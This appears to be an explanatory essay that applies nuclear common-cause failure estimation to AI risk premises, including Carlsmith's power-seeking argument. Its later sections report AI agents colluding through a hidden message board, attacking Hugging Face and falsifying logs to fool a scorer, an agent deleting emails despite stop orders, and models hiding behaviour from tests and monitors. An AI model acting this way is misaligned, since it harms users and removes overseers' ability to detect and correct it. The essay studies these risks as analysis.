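Regulators have set requirements without waiting for these estimates. According to Ma and colleagues, regulators require redundant and diverse digital systems mainly to limit the damage from external failures. Under a policy dating from 1993, the NRC also asks applicants to assume that a common-cause failure disables the digital protection system, and to reassess the accidents in the plant's safety analysis on that assumption. If the plant would lose a safety function, it needs a different way to perform that function.

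An applicant can check whether a design copes with a shared software failure without estimating how likely that failure is. Suppose four digital channels start the emergency cooling pumps. The applicant assumes all four fail during a pipe break and looks for another way to start the pumps, perhaps a hard-wired switch in the control room. If the core can go 30 minutes without cooling and operators would reach the switch within ten, the design passes. If it can go only five minutes, the plant needs an automatic backup.

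Relying on a diverse backup avoids estimating how often identical channels fail together, but requires a judgement about whether the backup is independent of them. The IAEA's 1992 procedures treat fully diverse components as not susceptible to common-cause failure, but warn analysts to check for identical parts inside them. Treating a backup as fully diverse sets the shared-cause probability to zero, which is more optimistic than any beta factor in the IEC table. For example, if the digital channels all fail on one demand in 10,000 and the backup independently fails on one in 100, both fail on one demand in a million. A shared sensor that disables both on one demand in 100,000 would make that probability about eleven times as high.

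Another drawback of assuming the failure is that the requirement is the same whether a software fault would occur once in a century or once in a million years, so the analysis can't show whether a second backup would be worth its price. In 2023 the NRC's commissioners expanded the policy to let applicants use risk-informed arguments for measures other than diversity. An applicant who makes such an argument needs some estimate of how likely the software failure is, and so faces the same lack of data.

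### What evidence could correct each number

A checklist's beta factor comes from engineers' opinions about defences, and data from a single plant can rarely show that it is wrong. Suppose the checklist gives a pair of channels a beta factor of 2% when the true value is 10%. In 50 failures, the analyst would expect one double failure if the factor were 2% and five if it were 10%, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. But if each channel fails once every ten years, one pair would take 250 years to produce 50 failures, while a hundred similar pairs would take two and a half years. The six Norwegian installations had 795 hidden dangerous failures between them, so an industry that pools its records can test its checklists. The most informative test would compare joint failures in high-scoring and low-scoring systems, because it would show whether the scores predict them.

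For the gas-cooled reactors, the estimate comes mostly from the prior. New failures can raise it much faster than they can lower it. After the 14 invented failures, one complete failure would raise the α4 from the American pump prior more than sixfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0058. Another 14 failures with no complete failure among them would instead lower it by only about 6%. The operators of a small fleet could therefore discover quickly that their estimate was too low, but the fleet might close before they had enough data to discover an overestimate.

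The assumption that all the software fails can't be too optimistic, since no worse outcome is possible for those channels. The claim that the backup is independent could still be wrong, and engineers can look for evidence against it before an accident by tracing the backup's power supply, sensors and maintenance crew, and by testing whether operators reach the switch in time. These checks would find a shared sensor but could miss a weakness nobody thought to look for, like the shaft packing that failed in 1998 on both the motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps.

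## AI risk premises and the evidence on how they depend on each other

An AI risk premise is one of the claims that must all hold for a given argument that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith drafted an argument with six such premises and gave each a probability. The argument, published in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), concerns AI systems that seek power over people because power would help them achieve their goals. It considers systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for them.

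The table paraphrases the six steps, which all refer to the period up to 2070.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
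| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. A year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%, according to a summary of the report, *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. Small changes to the steps would double the product. If each of the first five probabilities rose by about 14% of its value, to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46%, the product would be 10%.

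### Conditional probabilities and the multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith's six probabilities can be multiplied whether or not the premises are independent, because each one after the first is conditional on the earlier steps. His 40% for step 5, for example, is the probability that power-seeking AI disempowers humanity given that steps 1 to 4 have all come true. The separate failure probabilities of two pumps can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. The calculation equivalent to Carlsmith's multiplies the first pump's failure probability, 0.01, by 0.030, the probability that the second pump fails given that the first has.

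People may not estimate the conditional probabilities well. To judge step 5, Carlsmith has to imagine a future in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and ask what else would probably be true of that future. If the steps share causes, someone who asks only how likely disempowerment seems today will underestimate the conditional probability.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Steps 3 and 5 each hold with probability 0.7 if it is hard and 0.1 if it is easy, so each has an overall probability of 0.4. The probability that both hold is 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.25, so the probability of step 5 given step 3 is 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625. Replacing the 40% for step 5 with 62.5% would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 8.0%.

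Critics call this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone divides a claim into many stages, gives each a moderate probability without fully conditioning on the earlier ones, and gets a product that is too low. In a reply to comments on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith agrees that this is a concern but argues that leaving a claim undivided risks hiding how many conditions must hold for it to be true. Because of the concern, the draft report includes an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises.

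Combining premises gives a simple check on the estimates. Carlsmith's probabilities for steps 4 and 5 multiply to 0.65 × 0.40 = 26%. If the same person gives 40% when asked about both steps as a single claim, at least one of the answers is wrong, and the total could be 7.9% instead of 5.1%. The check doesn't show which answer is better.

Nate Soares and Eli Lifland, two reviewers of Carlsmith's report, object that it multiplies only the probabilities of steps needed for a catastrophe, so each added step lowers the estimated risk. An analyst could instead list what must happen for humanity to come through safely. With five requirements, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the probability of safety is 0.8⁵, or 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of something going wrong. Both calculations are valid, and a perfectly consistent person would get the same answer from each. But people who hesitate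 to give probabilities near 0 or 1 will get a low risk from the first list and a high one from the second. Carlsmith partly addresses this in an appendix, which also states the argument as a case that no such catastrophe will happen.

Dependence can also lower a conditional probability. A failure in step 4 that caused a trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into strict controls, which would make step 5 less likely. If that lowered the probability of step 5 to 25%, Carlsmith's total would fall to 3.2%. Common-cause parameters in nuclear risk models can't represent this effect, because they only add to the probability of joint failure.

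### Limits on a joint probability

Sometimes an analyst has only the separate probability of each premise, with no conditional estimates. These still set limits. Two premises cannot both be true more often than the less likely one is true, and they must overlap if their probabilities add up to more than 1:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

If premises A and B have probabilities P(A) = 0.4 and P(B) = 0.3, their joint probability lies between 0 and 0.3. It is 0 if the premises exclude each other, 0.12 if they are independent, and 0.3 if B is never true without A.

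For premises this likely, assuming independence can understate the joint probability by a factor of at most 2.5. The possible error is much larger for two pumps that each fail on one demand in a hundred. Their joint failure probability can be anything from 0 to 0.01, and independence gives 0.0001, a hundred times below the upper limit. The possible error is small when both premises are very likely. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the joint probability must be between 0.7 and 0.8, and independence gives 0.72.

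The range of possible joint probabilities grows with the number of premises. For n premises, the upper limit is still the smallest single probability, and the lower limit is the sum of the probabilities minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative. Carlsmith's six figures are conditional probabilities, so multiplying them gives a single joint probability of 5.1%. Someone who mistook them for separate probabilities could conclude only that the joint probability was between 0 and 40%. Asking people for conditional estimates therefore yields much more information than asking about each premise alone, provided they answer the question as posed.

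### What the published reviews contain

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft, and twelve agreed to have their comments and estimates published. Nine of the twelve gave a probability for every step. The last column shows each reviewer's overall estimate, which did not have to come from multiplying the step probabilities.

| Reviewer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Product | Stated overall |
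|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
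| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Of the other three, David Wallace put the overall risk at 2%, an anonymous computer scientist put it below 0.001%, and Soares put it above 77%. Soares used three broad steps instead of six.

Daniel Kokotajlo is the only one of the nine reviewers whose overall estimate (65%) is far from the product of his steps (44%). Part of the gap may come from routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out. Lifland, for example, gave 30% for Carlsmith's argument but 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. Kokotajlo also raised the multiple-stage fallacy, so his overall estimate may include a correction for conditional estimates that still felt too low. The numbers alone aren't enough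 to tell these explanations apart. Most of the other reviewers probably just multiplied their steps, so the close agreement in their rows isn't evidence that their conditional estimates are good.

The anonymous engineer's answers look more like they were conditioned on the earlier steps. The engineer gave step 4 only 10%, thinking that warning signs and corrections would very likely prevent a trillion-dollar failure, but put the probability of disempowerment at 90% if such a failure happened anyway. A natural reading is that the engineer thought that if corrections had failed once, they would generally not work in that world.

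David Thorstad's estimate is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and steps 3 and 5 together account for a factor of 32,000. Thorstad doubted that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power (step 3) and that they could disempower humanity permanently (step 5). Whether his 0.5% for step 5 is sensible depends on whether these doubts are separate. Someone could learn that the first doubt was wrong and still hold the second. If both doubts had the same source, though, learning that step 3 was true would remove much of the reason for doubting step 5. Even raising step 5 a hundredfold, to 50%, would bring his total only to 0.002%.

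### Correlation between reviewers' answers

Reviewers who gave a high probability for one step tended to do so for others. The strongest correlation is between steps 3 and 5, at 0.81 across the ten reviewers who answered both, including Wallace, or 0.68 without Thorstad's extreme answers. Of the ten pairs among the first five steps, eight are positively correlated and two negatively. With only ten reviewers, who were not randomly sampled, chance could easily produce the weaker correlations.

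These correlations describe the reviewers' outlooks and don't directly measure how the premises depend on each other in the world, but they matter when combining the reviews. If a reader thinks each of the nine reviewers in the table is equally likely to be right, the reader's probability of catastrophe is the average of the nine products, 11.2%. Averaging the answers to each step and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%.

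The second method is wrong here because it combines Kokotajlo's estimate for step 3 with Thorstad's for step 5, and nobody holds that combination. Uncertainty about which reviewer is right acts as a shared cause because it moves the estimates for several steps up or down together. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, since Kokotajlo and Lifland account for 73% of the 11.2% and the median of the nine products is only 3.5%.

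The correlations between premises also depend on how finely an author divides the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to its own claims and notes that the two sets are closely related but not identical. Its claims include that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, and that some capable, misaligned systems (those pursuing goals their developers did not intend) will seek power. Estimates for one argument's steps can't simply be used for another's, much as failure counts change when analysts redraw a component's boundary.

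### Conditional forecasts that can be checked sooner

Reviewers can't check the 40% estimate for step 5 against the outcome until 2070, and even then a single outcome would provide little evidence of whether the estimate was good. Forecasters can make conditional estimates more testable by linking the distant outcome to an event that will or won't happen within a few years. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, to find questions whose answers would change the interviewees' minds about AI risk. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, given each possible answer.

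By the superforecasters' own estimates, the average question of this kind that resolves by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Informativeness here measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds when a question resolves. Once it does, researchers can check whether the forecasters revise their estimates as their conditional forecasts said they would, but not whether the revisions were the right size.

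Recent evidence bears most directly on step 1 of Carlsmith's argument. Raising that step's probability from 0.65 to 1 would raise his total from 5.1% to 7.9% if his other figures stayed the same. But his later figures are conditional on advanced systems arriving at some time before 2070, which averages over many possible dates. Early arrival would leave less time to learn how to control such systems, so someone who learns that step 1 came true early may need to revise the later figures as well.

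### One incident involving hundreds of agents

Surveys record what people believe about dependence. A few studies instead count AI systems that fail together, although none of them observes a catastrophe.

The largest recent case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that work through long tasks on their own. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

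Of the agents that used the message board, 58% joined, but they made up at most 3.5% of all agents launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. The estimate for the Norwegian level transmitters likewise depended on how many transmitters the shared cause could have reached. An agent that never found the board could not join, so 58% is closer to the probability of joining given exposure. It may still be too high, because many of the agents that found the board were already looking for a way to cheat.

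The agents had several things in common that an engineer would call coupling factors. They ran on a small number of models and all installed software through one shared system, which let them notice each other. Many had also received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, which gave them a common reason to look for ways around the rules. Separate installation systems would have removed the channel they used, but the agents could still have misbehaved individually.

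For estimating how often AI systems fail together, the incident counts as one event involving hundreds of agents rather than 700 independent observations, because the agents influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues traced work in nine of 30 randomly chosen agent runs back to assignments from a single coordinating agent. Much of this influence resembles a failure cascading from one component to the next more than a shared cause acting on each component directly.

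It also contains some evidence of dependence between misbehaviour and monitoring failure. The agents researched ways to alter the records of their actions because they wrongly believed that the test's automated scorer would read those records. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small in scale. So some agents that broke the rules also damaged the evidence that people would use to catch them. A risk assessment that multiplied the probability of misbehaviour by an ordinary failure rate for monitoring would miss this link.

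The incident comes closest to step 4 of Carlsmith's argument, since deployed agents acted together in ways nobody had authorised. But the damage was far below a trillion dollars, and the agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. The incident provides little evidence about whether such behaviour could grow into the permanent loss of human control in step 5.

### Correlated errors and shared weaknesses

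*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured a simpler kind of joint failure by comparing the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, as did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

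The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often both fail or the probability that one fails when the other does. If each model errs on 20% of questions, both could err on anywhere from 0 to 20% of them. An analyst would need the count of joint errors to find the actual share. Independence would predict 4%, and part of any excess over that would reflect questions that are simply hard.

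Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models while allowing for each model's accuracy. They too found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and also that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. When developers use one AI model to check another, a checker with the same blind spots offers less protection than developers would expect from its error rate alone.

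Test answers are only indirect evidence about any premise concerning catastrophe. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong has not pursued a goal of its own, and two models that make the same factual mistake might behave quite differently if given power. The studies bear most directly on whether AI-based checking would stop a misaligned system. They show that errors overlap on exam-like questions, but nobody knows how closely that overlap matches the overlap in cases of deliberate deception.

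Dung and Mai (2025) study dependence among safeguards in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Alignment techniques are methods for making AI systems act as their developers intend, and developers often hope that several imperfect ones will together provide good protection. But adding more techniques would be useless if every technique failed under the same conditions. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail, to see which conditions would defeat several at once.

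Their analysis resembles an engineer's search for coupling factors more than an alpha-factor estimate. It can identify two techniques that would fail for the same reason, which is useful when choosing a third. But it relies on reasoning about how the techniques work, so a developer can't use it to determine whether the probability of a shared failure is one in ten or one in a thousand. The beta-factor checklists had the same weakness before anyone compared them with maintenance records.

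### Capability as a possible shared cause

A more capable AI system is more useful, which strengthens the incentive to deploy it in step 2. It may also be better at hiding its actions, causing damage and resisting correction, which would make steps 3, 4 and 5 all more likely. Step 1 doesn't remove this dependence, because it requires only that AI pass a threshold, and the likelihood of the later steps could differ greatly between systems just above that threshold and systems far beyond it.

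In a related point about warning signs, Soares argues that only a narrow band of capability would let AI do enormous damage while people could still correct it. If so, steps 4 and 5 would usually both be true or both be false. This link would be strongest if capabilities escalated extremely rapidly, a case Carlsmith says his report gives less attention than some others do. The main counterargument, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's review, is that advanced AI would also help people find and correct misaligned systems. Capability could then be a shared cause of harm and protection, and its net effect would depend on who has the better systems.

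A current safety assessment has the same structure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. Others are that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour in general, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from more limited kinds of misalignment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside explanation of the report, describes the misalignment section as more formal than those on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons.

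Several of these claims become weaker if the first is false. Anthropic bases its confidence that its models are not severely misaligned partly on tests of their behaviour, but a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and behave well during it. It might also evade later monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its assessment, that covert capabilities could be stronger than it believes and that capabilities could change suddenly as models grow.

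An invented example shows the effect of such a link. Suppose a developer tests a misaligned model before release and monitors it afterwards. Each safeguard misses the problem 5% of the time if the model is poor at hiding its behaviour and 50% of the time if it is good at hiding it, and within each case the two safeguards fail independently. With a 10% chance that the model is good at hiding, each safeguard has an overall failure probability of 9.5%. Multiplying the two as if they were independent overall gives a joint failure probability of 0.9%. The correct figure is 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.7%, three times higher, and 92% of it comes from the case where the model is good at hiding.

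If the next model has a 50% chance of being good at hiding, the probability that both safeguards fail rises to 12.6%, even though the developer has not changed either of them. A long record of successful monitoring of less capable models would not reveal this increase. Nuclear analysts face a milder version of this problem when they pool old events, because pumps do not become better at evading inspections.

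*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives some reason to think that real assessments depend heavily on capability. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its models low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

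If the three METR reviewers (Jurkovic and colleagues) are right, most of the protection in Anthropic's argument comes from one claim, so its several claims provide less redundancy than their number suggests. The reviewers relied on judgement and did not count failures. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their agreement that risk was low is therefore not a fully independent second estimate. Their criticisms deserve more weight than that agreement, because the reviewers reached them using evidence that Anthropic selected.

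The limit on capability may not last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used much more non-public data and agreed that the catastrophic risk from mid-July's models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A model could become skilled at AI research without becoming skilled at concealment. But if models speed up the research that produces their successors, the capability limits that kept the July estimate low could change faster than evidence about alignment training and safeguards accumulates.

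## Applying the nuclear estimation steps to two AI risk premises

Knowing that two AI risk premises share causes doesn't tell us how probable one is if the other is true. Nuclear analysts estimate that kind of conditional probability from a handful of ambiguous events, and applying their steps to two premises shows which steps still work. Premise A is that developers deploy seriously misaligned AI systems. Premise B is that attempts to correct those systems fail.

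### Defining the joint event

A nuclear event has to meet written criteria before it counts as a common-cause failure. The AI premises need equally definite wording, because a small change in wording can change whether an episode counts. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an AI agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while ignoring its user's repeated commands to stop. B happened in this episode if it means that a system ignores an order to stop, but evidently not if it means that people never regain control, since the agent later acknowledged breaking its instructions.

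An analyst can also grade episodes by severity instead of coding each one as yes or no. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report described in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Each grade could have its own probability, much as double and triple failures have their own alpha factors.

B also has a probability only given A, because nobody can correct a misaligned system that doesn't exist. The joint probability is therefore P(A) × P(B given A), and all the dependence is in the second factor. Like the probabilities of Carlsmith's later steps, that factor is easy to underestimate, because a seriously misaligned system that reaches deployment has already got past its developer's tests and may be unusually hard to correct.

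### Listing the shared causes

Three of the seven failure conditions that Dung and Mai apply to alignment techniques could plausibly bring about both premises:

- Deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals, could get the system through training and later help it resist correction.
- A developer unwilling to pay a "safety tax", the cost in money or performance of making a system safe, might release it too early and then hesitate to withdraw it.
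- A sudden jump in capability could outrun both the safety training and the plans for correcting mistakes.

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, suggests a fourth by arguing that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind AI capabilities. Poor detection could let a misaligned system through and leave people unaware that it needs correcting.

This step transfers well because it requires no failure counts. It still requires judgement, and even a careful analysis can be inconsistent. In Dung and Mai's table, four of the seven techniques fail under early deceptive alignment, but in their text a fifth also fails. This is iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems.

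### Collecting precursors

A precursor is a lesser event that resembles part of the feared accident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London have built the nearest AI counterpart to the nuclear event database. They looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions.

They collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. A language model narrowed these to 183,420 possible reports, and a stronger model scored each report from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

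The nuclear database recorded 13 common-cause events in four years. The AI count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of possible reports grew by a factor of only 1.7. The Loss of Control Observatory, which seems to have grown out of this project, logged more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure (The News International, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high*, 2026). More misbehaviour, more use of agents and more willingness to post about them could all have contributed.

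These collections still miss many incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, other developers found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Matias and Zhang also want reporting to cover openly available models, because University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A developer's records would not show what people do with a model on their own machines.

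### Scoring the precursors

The 0–9 score measures the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the behaviour, although it looks a little like the fractions in an impact vector. Shaffer Shane and colleagues intend it as a guide to what deserves investigation, not as a likelihood. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. Dividing each score by nine and adding the results would give 411 joint failures, an absurd total for a collection that contains no catastrophe.

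In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice. An analyst would probably score this episode low for premise B, since the maintainer noticed the behaviour and described it publicly.

Warning levels have a similar limitation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines five levels. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the institute placed three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2. The levels help people rank incidents, but a count of Level 2 incidents can't be converted into a count of joint failures.

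A usable score has to measure B directly. If B requires a catastrophe, every past episode scores zero based on what happened. A score above zero must therefore be the probability that correction would have failed in a more dangerous version of the episode, which the analyst has to describe.

Consistent scoring seems achievable. Two expert reviewers scored 52 posts with the published rubric, and their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that scored the full collection, reached 0.77 against the reviewers' consensus. But reviewers who agree on whether a post shows scheming may still disagree on whether correction would have failed. Some of the incidents involved Claude models, so human reviewers would be a useful check on its scores for those incidents.

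### Adjusting for the target case

An applicability factor could reduce an episode's weight, but for AI the analyst would have to adjust the score too. Most of the harm in the 698 incidents was minor or easy to undo, largely because agents worked with code and data that people could restore. The same disobedience in a power grid's control system might cause damage that no backup could repair. An episode that scores 0.05 as it happened might reasonably score 0.5 for the power grid, and the analyst can't tell from the record which score is right.

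This step transfers worst of all the steps. Its closest nuclear counterpart is mapping up, where the choice of ρ could change an event's contribution by a factor of 24. The AI adjustment is even less constrained, because in mapping up the imagined pumps in the larger group at least resemble the real ones.

### Choosing a prior

Nuclear priors come from pools of broadly similar equipment. There is no pool of AI catastrophes, so the prior mean has to come from judgement. Even among Carlsmith's reviewers, probability estimates for his fifth step ranged from 0.5% to 95%.

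The prior weight is easier to elicit than it sounds. An expert whose estimate is μ can say what it would become, μ′, after one clear failure of correction. The weight is then

(1 − μ′) / (μ′ − μ).

An expert's prior weight is 13 if they would move from 0.30 to 0.35, and about 2 if they would move from 0.30 to 0.53.

Experts who have followed the news also already know about many of the precursors. If their prior reflects the Hugging Face attack and the analyst then enters the attack as data, the attack is counted twice, as events from 2006 to 2015 can be in the American pump estimates. The analyst could avoid this by eliciting the prior first and using only later episodes as data.

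### An invented update

Every input in this example is invented. Suppose three past episodes resemble A, and an analyst scores them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for whether B followed. They add up to 1.5 failures of correction in three episodes. With prior mean μ and prior weight w, the updated estimate is

P(B given A) = (w × μ + 1.5) / (w + 3).

The last column assumes that P(A) is 0.4.

| Prior mean | Prior weight | P(B given A) | Probability of A and B |
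|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

The joint probability ranges from about 0.12 to 0.24. All four rows use the same episodes and the same P(A), so the range comes entirely from the choice of prior. With a prior weight of 2, three episodes shrink the gap between the two estimates from 0.30 to 0.12. With a weight of 50, the gap barely changes, and it would take 250 episodes to bring the estimates within 0.05 of each other.

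The range is not a confidence interval, and varying the other inputs gives a wider range. The next table starts from the first row, with a joint probability of 0.17, and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Probability of A and B |
|---|---|
| All three scores become 0.1 | 0.07 |
| All three scores become 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Each episode counts as only a tenth of an event | 0.13 |
| P(A) is 0.2 | 0.08 |
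| P(A) is 0.6 | 0.25 |

With a light prior, the scores affect the estimate more than the prior mean does. Using them also hides some uncertainty. If investigators later established whether correction had failed in each episode, the count would be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and P(B given A) would become 0.12, 0.32, 0.52 or 0.72, respectively.

More data could make the estimate worse. If the analyst enters all 698 incidents at full weight and gives each a B score of 0.05, because people usually fixed the damage, P(B given A) falls to between 0.07 and 0.09 even with a prior weight of 50, and the joint probability falls to about 0.03. Easily corrected mistakes by coding agents would then largely determine an estimate about far more capable systems.

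### How recent AI risk models treat dependence

Several groups have adapted nuclear methods to AI since 2025, mostly for deliberate misuse. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to place each risk in a broad band, such as one order of magnitude, and to document their assumptions. A band from 10% to 100% would hold every row of the first table above, which fairly reflects how little those figures differ. Wisakanto and colleagues handle dependence in part by multiplying conditional probabilities: the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does.

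Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give a fuller procedure and apply it to cyberattacks. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Experts work alone to estimate each quantity, then discuss and revise their answers. One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the team also tested language models as substitutes. To test whether a cybersecurity expert was reviewing the estimates attentively, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent, and the expert objected to all three.

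They combine the estimates in a Bayesian network. If an attacker's skill affects several steps, the network can include skill as a common parent, with arrows to those steps. The simulation also draws all its values from one expert at a time, which avoids the mistake of mixing an optimist's answer to one question with a pessimist's answer to another, as averaging Carlsmith's reviewers step by step did.

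Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people may attempt an attack when it is more likely to succeed, but their model leaves out this dependence. Suppose AI is either weak, with 10 attackers who each succeed 10% of the time, or strong, with 100 attackers who each succeed 50% of the time. If the two cases are equally likely and each attacker tries once, the expected number of successful attacks is 25.5. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 16.5.

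They also assume that alternative routes to the same goal succeed independently, which can make the estimate too high. If each of two routes has a 30% chance of working, independence gives a 51% chance that at least one works. If the attacker's skill determines both outcomes, so that the routes succeed or fail together, the chance is 30%. An analyst therefore can't assume that independence always biases an estimate in the same direction.

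A common parent requires someone to name the cause. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas as an option for when nobody can. A copula joins separate probability distributions into a joint one with a chosen strength of dependence. Murray and colleagues left copulas out for simplicity, and there is some reason to distrust them for extreme cases. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a copula fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted only half the observed rate at which all 67 failed, although the observed rate rests on 17 problems.

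Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts. They find that most current models assume independent parameters, which is "rarely justified", since a system good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Ten parameters have 45 pairs, each of which might need its own correlation, and uncertainty about the correlations could outweigh the benefit of including them. They take this as an argument for simple models. Carlsmith's six premises have 15 pairs, while A and B have only one.

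*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by some of the same researchers, had proposed using Bayesian networks to represent such dependence when deciding whether cyber risk has become intolerable. A standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, but the two premises may form one. If developers retrain a misaligned system and it learns to hide its behaviour better, the failure of the correction described in B makes A more likely in the next round. The analyst would have to give each round of deployment and correction its own part of the network.

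### Objections and replies

Alpha factors assume that the components in a group are interchangeable. Premises A and B are different kinds of claim, and B makes sense only after A. This is a good reason not to use alpha factors for the premises, but conditional probability doesn't require them to be interchangeable. O'Connor and Mosleh's General Dependency Model already links pumps with generators through their shared causes. The model needs a probability for each cause, and for AI those would come mostly from judgement.

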